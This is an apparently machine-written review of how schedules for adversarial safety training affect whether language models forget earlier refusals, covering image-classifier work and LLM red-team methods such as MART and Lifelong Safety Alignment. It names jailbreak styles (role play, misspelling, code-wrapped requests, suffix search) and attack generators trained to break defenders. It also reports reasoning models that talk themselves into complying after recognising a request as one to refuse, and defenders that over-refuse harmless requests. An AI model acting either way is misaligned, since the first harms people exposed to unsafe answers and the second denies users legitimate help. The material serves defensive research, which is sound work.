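# Choosing which attacks to train against, so that a language model keeps its earlier refusals

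## What is scheduled, and how forgetting is measured

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text, and it will continue a request for help with a phishing email about as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers change this with safety fine-tuning, which is further training on harmful requests paired with the behaviour they want, usually refusal. People then look for wordings that get around the refusal, such as presenting the request as a scene in a play or misspelling the incriminating words. In adversarial training, a program called the attack generator writes such attacks, and the model under training, called the defender, is trained to refuse them.

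A schedule is the rule for choosing which attacks to train against next, since no training run can include every attack at every step. The schedule matters because a model that trains on a new kind of attack can lose refusals it learned against an old one.

### How a defender learns to refuse

Refusal training usually starts with supervised examples. The developer collects harmful prompts, writes a refusal for each, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make those refusals likely. This takes few resources, but the resulting behaviour may be shallow. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that this training maps very different harmful prompts onto one formulaic response with few ties to the rest of the model's output, so later training easily overrides the pattern. This explanation is a hypothesis, though the paper does report that safety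 behaviour lasted better when the target responses were designed differently.

Reinforcement learning often comes next. The defender generates answers, a judge (usually another model) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the safety classifier Qwen3Guard as the judge. A safe answer gets a positive reward, and an unsafe or borderline one gets a penalty of the same size. Refusals learned this way can also weaken. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tracked the safety reward of Mistral and Qwen models during later fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and proposes a change to the reinforcement-learning step that preserves more of that reward.

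The attack generator takes a plain harmful request, the seed, and rewrites it into something the defender is more likely to answer. If the generator is a language model, it also needs training. An ordinary chat model tends to refuse to write attacks, so Yu and colleagues first fine-tune theirs on sample rewrites, then reward it when the defender gives an unsafe answer.

Training against attacks happens in stages, partly because attacks keep changing. Yu and colleagues point out that a fixed collection of attacks hardens the defender only against those attacks. New techniques appear after the collecting stops. Another reason is that a generator that trains against the defender finds that particular defender's weaknesses, so it can't produce the attacks for the second stage until the first is over.

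### Which type, which prompt, in what order

Papers often conflate decisions that are better treated separately. One is which type of attack to train against, such as role play or misspelling. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this decision for image classifiers, with an algorithm that picks one of 21 ways of distorting a picture at every training step.

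Replay requires choosing among individual stored prompts rather than whole kinds of attack. The defender may refuse one role-play prompt every time and comply with another half the time, a difference that the average for role play hides. The choice of examples seems to matter even when the later training has nothing to do with attacks. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, selected safety examples by the behaviour they demonstrate and by their spread over kinds of harm, and cut harmful outputs by up to 41 percent with only 0.05 percent extra training data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, by contrast, reports that adding safety samples does not reliably preserve safety. Both results can hold if the effect depends heavily on which samples are added.

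A curriculum orders attacks by difficulty, usually from easy to hard, either within a single attack type or across all of them. An attack that was hard for the defender may become easy as it trains, so an order fixed in advance becomes outdated.

This distinction matters when deciding which part of a system to credit for its results. The system of Yu and colleagues uses a bandit algorithm to pick stored prompts for replay, and a separate reward to push the generator towards neglected combinations of topic and style. Good results from the whole system are little evidence of whether a bandit should choose attack types.

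### Why one refusal can undo another

A defender has one set of weights for everything it does. There is no compartment for role play that training on misspelling leaves alone. Training computes a gradient, the direction in which the loss (the measure of error) rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way. Write $g_{\text{new}}$ for the gradient on the new attack, $g_{\text{old}}$ for the gradient on the old one and $\eta$ for the step size. The step then changes the loss on the old attack by roughly

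$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \,\langle g_{\text{old}}, g_{\text{new}} \rangle .$$

The brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way and negative when they conflict. For example, if a model had two weights, with gradients of (1, 2) on misspelling and (1, −1) on role play, the inner product would be 1 − 2 = −1. A training step on misspelling with a step size of 0.1 would lower the loss on misspelling by about 0.5 and raise the loss on role play by about 0.1.

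Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use the sign of this product to test whether an update would increase the loss on an earlier task. They store some examples from each earlier task, compute that task's gradient on them, and alter any update that conflicts with one of these gradients. The test relies on small steps and on stored examples that represent the old task well.

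The formula is also symmetrical, so if two attacks conflict at a given point, it predicts equal harm whichever one the developer trains on. Real training is not symmetrical. Wang and colleagues found that training image classifiers against small bounded pixel changes helped against most other distortions, such as fog and blur, while training on most of those distortions tended to weaken resistance to the pixel changes. A whole stage of training moves the weights a long way, and the gradients change as the weights move.

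When the weights move further, forgetting also depends on curvature and distance. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) bounds the rise in loss on a first task by $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights during training on the second task and $\rho$ measures how sharply the first task's loss curves around its solution. Wang and colleagues derive a related bound on how far the weights may safely drift. In Ung and Sun's experiments with LLaMA-2 7B, a model that learned BBQ, a test of social bias, and then ARC, a set of school science questions, lost 43 points of accuracy on BBQ. In the opposite order, it lost one point on ARC. Two of the three safety tasks had markedly sharper minima than the capability tasks, which fits the bound. But the safety tasks were mostly question answering about bias and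 toxicity, and the later training taught capabilities, so the experiment is evidence that order matters but only indirect evidence about whether training against one attack makes a model forget its refusals of another.

### The table and the forgetting measure

A developer can detect forgetting only by retesting the old attacks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed the standard record, a table with a row for each stage of training and a column for each task. For a defender, the columns are attack types and each entry is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that get an answer that a judge labels unsafe. The figures below are invented.

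| Stage | Defender trains on | ASR, role play | ASR, misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | role play | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | misspelling | 28% | 8% |
| 3 | a third attack type | 35% | 20% |

The usual measure of forgetting comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, who subtract a classifier's current accuracy on a task from its best earlier accuracy. With ASR, where lower is better, the subtraction turns round. If $a_{k,j}$ is the ASR of attack type $j$ after stage $k$, and $K$ is the last stage, then

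$$F_j = a_{K,j} - \min_{k<K} a_{k,j} .$$

Role play was at 10 percent earlier and ends at 35 percent, so its forgetting is 25 points. Misspelling was at 8 percent and ends at 20 percent, so its forgetting is 12 points. The average is 18.5 points. A negative value means that later training helped. For example, if misspelling had ended at 5 percent, its forgetting would be −3 points.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compare the final score with the score straight after training on the task, which gives the same result for the invented table. The two methods give different results when later training first helps and then hurts. Chaudhry and colleagues use the example of a task whose accuracy goes from 70 to 80, 60 and then 50 percent. Their measure records a loss of 30 points from the best earlier score, while the other records a loss of 20. But their measure is more sensitive to noise, since the lowest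 of several noisy ASR readings is low partly by chance. On 100 test prompts, an ASR whose true value is 10 percent has a standard error of 3 points, so measured forgetting of two or three points after many stages may be only noise.

The columns also have to stay comparable. If the generator keeps learning, a higher attack success rate at stage 3 may only mean that the attacks got better, so the developer needs either a fixed set of prompts or a frozen copy of the earlier generator. Yu and colleagues test saved generators against saved defenders in this way, and also define a forgetting statistic over attacks that once succeeded.

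A rise in ASR doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost anything. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. After harmless further training, the models often identified a request as one they should refuse and then produced a justification for helping. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) similarly criticizes the measure of Chaudhry and colleagues for counting a classifier's confusion between similar classes as forgetting. The distinction doesn't matter to someone exposed to the unsafe answer, but it may matter to someone choosing a remedy, because a refusal that the model still represents could take less training to restore than one it has to learn again.

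### Refusing everything

A model can also score low on forgetting because it never learned the task. For example, a defender that stays at 60 percent on role play through every stage has forgotten nothing. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure intransigence, which compares the model's score on a task it has just been trained on with that of a reference model trained on all the tasks together. If the reference model scored 5 percent on misspelling, the invented defender's 8 percent at stage 2 would count as 3 points of intransigence.

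A defender that refuses everything has zero ASR in every cell of the table and zero forgetting, but it is useless. So the table needs at least one more column for over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the defender refuses. These requests should include some that look dangerous, since the defender starts refusing those first. Yu and colleagues reproduce figures that suggest the size of the problem for MAGIC, an earlier method that trains attacker and defender together. Training Qwen2.5-14B with MAGIC cut ASR on one set of adversarial prompts from 58.3 to 7.6 percent, but it also cut compliance with the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, from 93.6 to 88.8 percent. Yu and colleagues build the trade-off into the reward, which penalizes the defender as much for refusing a harmless prompt as for failing to refuse a harmful one.

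### Bandits, and what training does to them

When a schedule chooses each attack based on how earlier ones did, statisticians call the choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler in front of several levers with unknown payouts. If she sticks to the lever that has paid best, she may miss a better one, but every pull she uses to find out costs her money. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces the problem to Thompson's work on clinical trials, and upper confidence bounds to Lai and Robbins.

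The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, tries every option once and from then on picks the option with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_k}} ,$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the average reward of option $k$ so far, $n_k$ the number of times the algorithm has chosen it, and $t$ the number of the round. The second term is a bonus for being little known. It shrinks as an option accumulates trials.

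Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a bonus. When each reward is either a success or a failure, the algorithm counts the successes $s_k$ and failures $f_k$ for each option. It represents uncertainty about the option's true success rate with the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+s_k,\,1+f_k)$, a curve that starts flat between 0 and 1 and narrows as trials accumulate. Each round, it draws one value from every option's distribution, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's counts with the result.

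Russo and colleagues give an example in which Thompson sampling and UCB choose differently. Two options have had 1,000 trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five trials with two successes. Thompson sampling picks the first option about 82 percent of the time, the third about 18 percent, and the second almost never. The UCB scores are roughly 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so UCB is certain to pick the third option.

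In a schedule, choosing an option means training on a batch of that attack type or replaying that prompt, and the designer has to define the reward. Rewarding successful attacks directs training to where the defender is weakest, while rewarding progress directs it to where the defender is learning fastest. With the second reward, the schedule may neglect an attack against which the defender makes no progress.

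Both rules assume that each option's chance of producing a reward stays fixed, but training keeps changing it. Training on role play makes role play succeed less often, so choosing an option changes its reward. Training on misspelling also changes the reward for role play, but the algorithm has no new role-play batch from which to measure the change. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the rewards as non-stationary and only partly observable.

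Old evidence then distorts a bandit's estimates. Suppose one in the invented table has 100 role-play trials on record from the end of stage 1, ten of them successful. By stage 3 the true success rate is 35 percent. Twenty new trials with seven successes raise the recorded average only to 17 in 120, or 14 percent, so role play still looks like a solved problem. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) prove in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* that when UCB uses its full history, a single change in the rewards can be enough to make its regret grow in proportion to the length of the run. Regret is the reward an algorithm misses by not always choosing the option that is best at the time.

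The obvious repair is to make the algorithm forget old rewards. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse one version of UCB that gives old rewards less weight and another that uses only a sliding window of recent rounds. Russo and colleagues do much the same for Thompson sampling by pulling the counts back towards their starting values every round. The drawback is that the algorithm must keep relearning what it has forgotten. Mendelson and Tadmor show that, whatever the window, the worst-case regret of sliding-window UCB over $T$ rounds grows at least as fast as about $T^{2/3}$, even when the rewards change at most once, while other algorithms achieve about $T^{1/2}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 10,000 compared with 1,000.

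These theorems also assume that the rewards change independently of the algorithm's choices. In adversarial training, the schedule itself causes much of the change, so the guarantees do not directly apply, and only experiments can justify a bandit schedule.

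## 2018 to 2025: image classifiers trained against many attacks

Researchers first studied this kind of forgetting in image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after pixel changes that a person would not notice. In adversarial training, a program searches for changes, up to a fixed size, that raise the classifier's loss on a picture. The classifier then trains on the altered picture with its original label.

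The search program is usually projected gradient descent (PGD). Let $x^0$ be the original picture as a list of pixel values, $y$ its label and $\epsilon$ the most that any pixel may change. One version with $k$ steps repeats

$$x^{i+1} = \Omega\!\left(x^i + \frac{\epsilon}{k}\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^i, y)\big)\right) .$$

The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss $L$. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so each step moves a pixel by $\epsilon/k$, and $\Omega$ keeps the result within the valid range of pixel values. With a single step, the attack is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM). More steps usually find more damaging changes within the same limit, so a developer can set the attack's strength by changing only the number of steps.

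Papers on image classifiers report robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly, so forgetting lowers the score.

### A curriculum of stronger attacks

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) gradually raised the number of PGD steps used in training. They found that the standard method, which trained against strong attacks from the beginning, overfitted to the attack in use. One of their classifiers, trained on the SVHN dataset of house numbers, reached 88 percent accuracy under the ten-step PGD attack used in its training, but only 9 percent under fifty steps and 5 percent under a hundred.

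Their curriculum begins with unaltered pictures, then moves to one-step attacks, two-step attacks, and so on, up to seven steps for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and ten for SVHN. After each pass through the training data, they test the classifier on held-out pictures against every attack strength used so far, and count a picture as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly every time. When this score has not improved for ten passes, they restore the weights that scored best and move to the next strength.

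The classifier lost its resistance to attacks from earlier lessons. On SVHN, accuracy under six-step and seven-step attacks was almost 100 percent after lesson 7, but by lesson 9, accuracy under the six-step attack had dropped below 10 percent. This is odd, because a classifier that can withstand a nine-step attack should easily withstand a cruder one within the same limit. A plausible explanation is that the classifier had learned to recognize the pixel changes typical of each attack instead of becoming resistant in general. These changes depend on the number of steps. In the formula above, a six-step attack moves pixels in multiples of $\epsilon/6$ and a nine-step attack in multiples of $\epsilon/9$.

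Their remedy was batch mixing. In lesson $l$, each batch contains equal shares of attacks of every strength from 0 to $l$. This works like replay, except that the developer can regenerate old attacks instead of storing them. For a ResNet-50 on SVHN, the share of pictures classified correctly at every attack strength in the curriculum rose from 10.7 to 79.0 percent. On CIFAR-10, where there was less forgetting, it rose from 67.5 to 73.4 percent.

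But mixing also made the classifier much worse against attacks stronger than those in the curriculum. When Cai and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network with a wider set of attacks, including PGD with up to 100 steps, it scored 41.1 percent when trained with the curriculum alone and 2.9 percent when trained with the curriculum and mixing. They fixed this by rounding each pixel to one of 16 levels before classification, which leaves an attacker fewer distinct changes to choose from. With rounding, mixing raised the score by 3 to 13 points, depending on the dataset and network.

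The full method scored 69.3 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.2 percent for standard adversarial training. The 69.3 percent is probably too high. Cai and colleagues note that earlier work had broken rounding when it was used as the only defence. *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training* (Wang and Ding, 2025) compared recent defences under AutoAttack, a demanding collection of attacks, with the same pixel limit. The best of them reached 64.0 percent, with the help of a million synthetic training pictures. It is more likely that the 2018 attacks missed weaknesses than that the 2018 method is still ahead. The evidence of forgetting doesn't depend on this score, because it comes from the classifier failing against attacks it had once withstood.

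### Several types of attack at once

The curriculum varies the strength of one attack. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether a classifier can resist different types of attack, such as slight changes to every pixel, large changes to a few pixels, and small rotations.

They prove that in a simple setting, no classifier can resist both types of attack. Their artificial pictures belong to one of two classes and contain two kinds of evidence. One strong feature usually matches the class, and only a large change can flip it. The other features are each weakly correlated with the class but are reliable when added together. A large change to one of these weak features hardly affects the total, but a slight change to all of them reverses it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore fails against concentrated changes,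 and one that relies on the weak features fails against changes spread over the whole picture. At suitable limits on the size of the changes, no classifier can get its average error over the two attack types below one half, which it would get by always giving the same answer.

The conflict between attack types is less extreme on real pictures. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, training against several types at once usually added 5 to 10 percent error compared with training against each type alone. So when a classifier trains against attacks in sequence, part of what looks like forgetting may be a conflict that would remain even if it trained against all of them together. A comparison with joint training is useful for this reason.

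Tramèr and Boneh propose two rules for joint training. Write $A_i(x)$ for the picture after an attack of type $i$, with $n$ types in all. The average rule and the worst-case rule minimize, respectively,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(A_i(x), y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_i \, L(A_i(x), y) .$$

The choice between the average and worst-case rules depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose each of three attack types fools a classifier on a different tenth of the pictures. The average error across the three types is 10 percent, but an attacker who can pick the best type for each picture succeeds on 30 percent. The worst-case rule trains the classifier against that attacker.

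Both rules need more computation than training against a single attack because they run every type of attack on every picture. Three ten-step attacks take 30 gradient computations per picture instead of ten, and the average rule then trains on three altered pictures instead of one. Tramèr and Boneh call efficient scaling an open problem.

Two later methods avoid most of this computation by drawing one attack type at a time. Stochastic Adversarial Training (SAT), from Madaan and colleagues in 2021, draws it with fixed probabilities. E-AT, from Croce and Hein in 2022, is more likely to draw the type the classifier is weakest against, so it needs a running estimate of robustness to each type. The November 2025 paper on Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, a bandit method, compares it with both.

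| Rule | What the classifier trains on | Attacks built per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Average | every type | $n$ |
| Worst case | the type with the highest loss | $n$ |
| SAT | one type, drawn with fixed probabilities | 1 |
| E-AT | one type, drawn more often if the classifier is weak against it | 1 |

Any rule that chooses attacks by where a model is weak depends on attack programs that can find the weakness. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST classifier against three types of pixel change, and it seemed to resist all of them. Its accuracy fell to 52 percent under attacks that do not use gradients. Training had made the classifier's gradients uninformative for two of the types, a failure known as gradient masking. In such a case, the worst-case rule would drop a type from training while it was still dangerous.

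Tramèr and Boneh's other accuracies may also be somewhat too high. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that they do not mention restarting their attacks from random points, which could have lowered the scores. As an alternative to the worst-case rule, which compares finished attacks, the paper proposes building a single attack by choosing the most damaging type of perturbation at each step.

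### Attacks that arrive one after another

These rules assume that the developer has every attack from the start. *Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) considers a classifier that is trained on attacks one after another, when the earlier training data is no longer available, for example because of privacy rules. The paper's method, AIR, uses pseudo-replay, which means training on substitutes made from the new attacks instead of on stored copies of the old ones.

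AIR keeps a copy of the classifier from before the new stage. It makes one set of substitutes for the old attack pictures by adding random noise to the new ones and then rotating, cropping, flipping or partly erasing them. It makes another set by blending pairs of new attack pictures. On both sets, a penalty pushes the new classifier's output towards that of the old copy. A second penalty keeps the new classifier's output on an attack picture close to its output on the altered version. The idea is that all attacks on a picture lie close to the original, so a classifier that preserves its old behaviour near the new attacks should also preserve much of it on the old ones.

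In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the classifier trained first against PGD, then against FGSM, and finally on unaltered pictures. The table gives its accuracy in percent at the end of the sequence.

| Training method | PGD (first) | FGSM (second) | Unaltered (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training in sequence | 21.87 | 36.80 | 84.59 |
| AIR | 42.35 | 52.44 | 76.66 |
| Feature extraction | 44.42 | 53.63 | 73.77 |
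| Joint training on all three | 44.36 | 51.35 | 70.62 |

AIR closed about nine-tenths of the gap in PGD accuracy between standard training and joint training, but lost eight points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. It beat joint training on the other two tasks, so joint training is a useful reference but not a strict upper limit. Zhou and Hua suggest that the earlier attacks may serve as a kind of pretraining for the later ones.

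In the third row, feature extraction, an older method that usually freezes most of the network after the first task, did better than AIR on both attacks. But in the reverse order, it ended with only 38 percent accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with AIR's 76 percent. This makes sense if features learned against a strong attack also work for easier pictures, while features learned on unaltered pictures are a poor basis for resisting attacks. AIR's advantage is that it works reasonably well in both orders.

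Zhou and Hua found more forgetting when training went from hard attacks to easy ones than from easy to hard. However, Cai and colleagues saw severe forgetting even in the easy-to-hard order. The main experiments with AIR use only FGSM and PGD, which are weaker and stronger versions of much the same search, so the experiments are better evidence about changes in an attack's strength than about changes in technique.

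A developer who can keep some old data must choose which examples to keep. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents SSEAT, a method that chooses them by the classifier's uncertainty. SSEAT alters each picture in several ways, such as shifting its colours or cutting out a patch, and counts how often the classifier gives its most common answer. If eight of ten versions get the same label, the uncertainty is 0.2. SSEAT sorts the pictures by uncertainty and takes them at even intervals, so that the saved set includes both typical pictures and ones close to the boundary between classes. It also penalizes the classifier for drifting from its previous version on the replayed pictures.

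On CIFAR-10, after a sequence of five attacks, SSEAT raised accuracy on FGSM from 68.2 to 74.9 percent and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 60.5 to 81.9 percent, compared with the same training sequence without replay or the penalty. This is good evidence for replay but weaker evidence for the selection rule, because the ablation, which adds the parts of the method separately, compares selected replay with no replay and omits randomly selected replay. The buffer held 1,000 pictures and each attack supplied only 1,000, so after the first stage there was nothing to select. The tests were also black-box, meaning the attacker had no access to the classifier's weights, so the scores can't be compared with those for AIR.

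Another approach gives the network some separate parts, which an ordinary network lacks. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) starts from a large pretrained model with frozen weights and adds small trainable modules called experts. Each new attack type gets its own router, a single layer that decides which experts to use and how much each one contributes. All attack types share the experts, so when a new attack arrives, the method averages the old and new weights of the most active ones.

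The attack type is unknown at test time, so a separate network, the sentinel, chooses the router. To train the sentinel without storing old images, the method keeps only the mean and covariance of the features from each earlier attack and draws artificial examples from them.

Wang, Wang and Qian trained classifiers on five attacks in sequence, beginning with FGSM, using the ImageNet-1K dataset. After all five stages, accuracy on FGSM was 48.2 percent for the baseline and 68.6 percent for the full method. Shared experts with a common router accounted for only six points of that gain, and adding the sentinel with separate routers contributed ten more. But accuracy on the last attack also rose, from 58.1 to 69.8 percent, and there was no later training that could have made the classifier forget that attack. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a better classifier overall. The main results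 don't compare the method with training on all the attacks at once, so it's unclear how much forgetting remains. Routing also gives attackers a new target, because an image that misleads the sentinel could be sent to the wrong router.

### Forgetting within a single attack

A classifier can forget even when the attack program never changes. PGD builds each attack from the classifier's current weights, so the attacks change whenever the weights do. *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Shi and Liu, 2024) treats the attacks from different iterations as samples from different distributions, and uses this to explain why a curriculum can help.

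Wang and Ding tested for forgetting. They divided ordinary adversarial training into five stages, saved the attacked pictures that the classifier got right in each stage, and tested it on them again at the end. Average accuracy on the saved sets had dropped from 100 percent to 90 percent on CIFAR-10 and to 76 percent on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset. On the set saved in the first stage of TinyImageNet training, it had dropped to 59 percent. Some of this drop is due to how the pictures were selected, because accuracy on a set that starts with only correct answers can't improve, and any borderline picture that the classifier later gets wrong counts as a loss.

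A second experiment avoids that problem but is less like ordinary training. Wang and Ding saved all the attacks from the end of each stage and trained a new classifier on the saved sets, one after another. Its accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 set fell from 93.3 to 42.2 percent. Attacks change gradually in ordinary training, so it probably causes less forgetting.

The remedy penalizes the classifier when its outputs on the current attacks differ from those of copies saved at earlier stages, with more weight on copies that gave the correct label a high probability. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 47.7 to 51.6 percent. Plain replay, with room for 500,000 stored examples, reached only 47.8 percent and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by more than two points. Replay probably did poorly because the stored attacks were generated with PGD to fool an earlier version of the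 classifier, and may have posed little danger to the current one.

### What does not carry over to language

These methods rely on two properties of images that prompts do not have. First, the permitted attacks can be defined precisely. A common limit allows each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little to turn a cat into a dog, so the correct label stays the same. Second, pixel values are effectively continuous, so PGD can follow the gradient to an adversarial example in a few steps.

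There is no agreed limit of this kind for rewriting a harmful request. A role-play version may share almost no words with the original, and counting the changed words would not show whether both are requests for the same thing. A rewrite can also become harmless, and training the defender to refuse it then produces over-refusal. The developer therefore needs a judge, which can make mistakes, to decide whether a rewrite is still an attack.

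The schedules also work differently for prompts than for images. The worst-case rule approximates a maximum over a known set of image attacks, but for prompts it can only find the worst of those the generator wrote. A curriculum for images can use the number of PGD steps as a measure of difficulty. Prompts have no equivalent, so the developer has to estimate difficulty from how often an attack succeeds against a particular defender.

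Pseudo-replay has a similar problem, because AIR depends on old and new attacks lying close together. Wang, Wang and Qian warn that it may fail when attack types differ widely, and role play and misspelling have less in common than FGSM and PGD. A list of attack types also doesn't cover their combinations. Even for images, Tramèr and Boneh found that mixing pixel noise with a small rotation can cause more errors than letting the attacker choose either one. Someone attacking a language model can easily put misspelled words inside a role play.

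## 2023 to 2025: language models retrained in rounds of attack and defence

At first, people wrote most of the attacks used to train language models. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 350 people wrote 14 batches of prompts over several months for Meta's safety work on Llama 2-Chat. The developers alternated between new attacks and retraining.

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers replaced many of the people who wrote attacks with attack generators, but still trained models in rounds. Any method that runs in rounds includes a schedule, although researchers rarely used that term. They had to decide which attacks the defender would train on in each round and what to do with attacks from earlier rounds.

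### MART: only the latest attacks

Ge and colleagues started with a LLaMA model of 65 billion parameters and about 1,700 handwritten adversarial prompts for training. In each round, the attack generator wrote variations on the prompts that had succeeded in the previous round. The defender answered them, and two reward models scored each answer for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the generator, and answers that scored well on both measures became training data for the defender.

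The defender therefore trains mostly on attacks it has just handled well. In the middle rounds, a successful attack adds no training example, so the defender can improve against it only by training on similar prompts. Because the selection sometimes left too few examples, Ge and colleagues added answers in the first round that the defender wrote with a safety instruction in front of the prompt, and in the last round they sampled several answers per prompt.

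The implied schedule is to train only on the newest attacks. Each round continues from the defender's previous weights and reuses no earlier prompts. The generator can't be relied on to reproduce them either, because it builds new prompts from those that succeeded in the last round. Once the defender reliably refuses a technique, the generator tends to stop using it, so a later loss of that refusal could go unnoticed.

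After four rounds, the share of unsafe answers on a fixed set of adversarial prompts had fallen from 31.4 to 4.8 percent. These figures come from the safety reward model that also selected the training data. Human raters found a smaller drop, from 17.2 to 8.0 percent. The rate fell in every round on both fixed test sets, which is some evidence against widespread forgetting, but the average could fall even if the rate rose for one topic or style. Ge and colleagues did not report how later defenders performed on attacks from earlier rounds. They stopped after the fourth round because only about 10 percent of the new attacks succeeded, too few to supply the next round.

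The form caught on. By May 2025, *MTSA* (2025), a method for conversations with several turns, used MART as a baseline.

### Lifelong Safety Alignment: start again with everything

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the defender to its first checkpoint in every round and trained it on all the successful attacks collected so far.

The first defender, $M_0$, is RR, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened by changing its internal representations. The attack generator, which the paper calls the Meta-Attacker, is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It starts with strategies that GPT-4o extracts from ten papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). It applies them to 4,000 harmful requests, and two judge models sort the attempts into separate buffers for successes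 and failures.

The Meta-Attacker next receives the failed attempts at a request, analyses why they failed and proposes new strategies and prompts, eight in the first pass and one in each later pass. It stops after five passes, or once 95 percent of the requests have a successful attack. Wang and colleagues fine-tune the Meta-Attacker on its successes halfway through and again at the end. They then collect refusals for the successful prompts and train $M_0$ on these and 20,000 ordinary conversations to produce $M_1$. In the second round, the Meta-Attacker attacks $M_1$, but Wang and colleagues again start from $M_0$ when they train $M_2$.

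Restarting removes the usual cause of forgetting because the final defender trains on a single mixture, as in joint training on images, rather than on one round after another. Old refusals can still weaken if attack types conflict, or if old attacks become a small part of the mixture. Restarting also takes more computation. If every round adds $n$ prompts, $T$ rounds of restarting process $nT(T+1)/2$ prompts in total, compared with $nT$ when each round uses only its own. For two rounds that is $3n$ instead of $2n$, but for twenty it is $210n$ instead of $20n$.

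Each round's weight in the mixture depends on how many of its attacks succeeded. A round in which the defender resisted most attacks contributes little, so the attacks that succeeded against the first defender probably dominate the data for the last one.

The table shows the share of 100 held-out harmful requests for which at least one of eight prompts succeeded. $A_0$ is the Meta-Attacker before the first round, $A_1$ after the first and $A_2$ after the second. Dashes mark combinations that the paper doesn't report.

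| Meta-Attacker | Against $M_0$ | Against $M_1$ | Against $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_0$ | 55% | – | – |
| $A_1$ | 73% | 4% | – |
| $A_2$ | – | 9% | 7% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The drop from 9 to 7 percent in the second round is two requests out of 100, which could easily be noise. The rates are high compared with those of other papers because a request counts as broken if any of eight prompts succeeds. If each prompt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, about 8 percent of requests would count as broken.

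The missing cells in the last column would show forgetting. Wang and colleagues did retest six known attacks after each round. The success rate of CodeAttack, which hides a request in a programming task, fell from 68.5 percent against $M_0$ to zero against $M_1$. The other five had success rates of 4 percent or less even at the start, and all six were at zero against $M_2$. The retests therefore showed no forgetting, but two rounds with restarts are a mild test. Wang and colleagues warn that more rounds may cause catastrophic forgetting.

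They also report that role play and fictional scenarios fell from about a quarter of the successful strategies in round one to under 5 percent in round two. This suggests that $M_1$ had learned to resist role play, but the share also depends on which strategies the Meta-Attacker tried.

One attack outside the training set, Simple Adaptive Attack, combines a jailbreak template with a random search over a suffix. It succeeded every time against $M_0$, 96 percent of the time against $M_1$ and 38 percent against $M_2$. The second round therefore seems to have helped against this attack, even though the Meta-Attacker's own success rate hardly changed.

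Average performance on ordinary tasks stayed at about 56 percent, although accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75 to 68 percent and the score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 29 to 43 percent. Over-refusal is harder to judge. To prevent it, Wang and colleagues put XSTest into the defender's training data, so XSTest could no longer serve as an independent test.

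### Self-RedTeam: no rounds and no memory

Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in June 2025, shortens the round to a single training step. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the same model weights for attacker and defender. The model first receives a seed prompt and an instruction to rewrite it as an attack. It then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. In each role, it writes out reasoning that is hidden from the other role.

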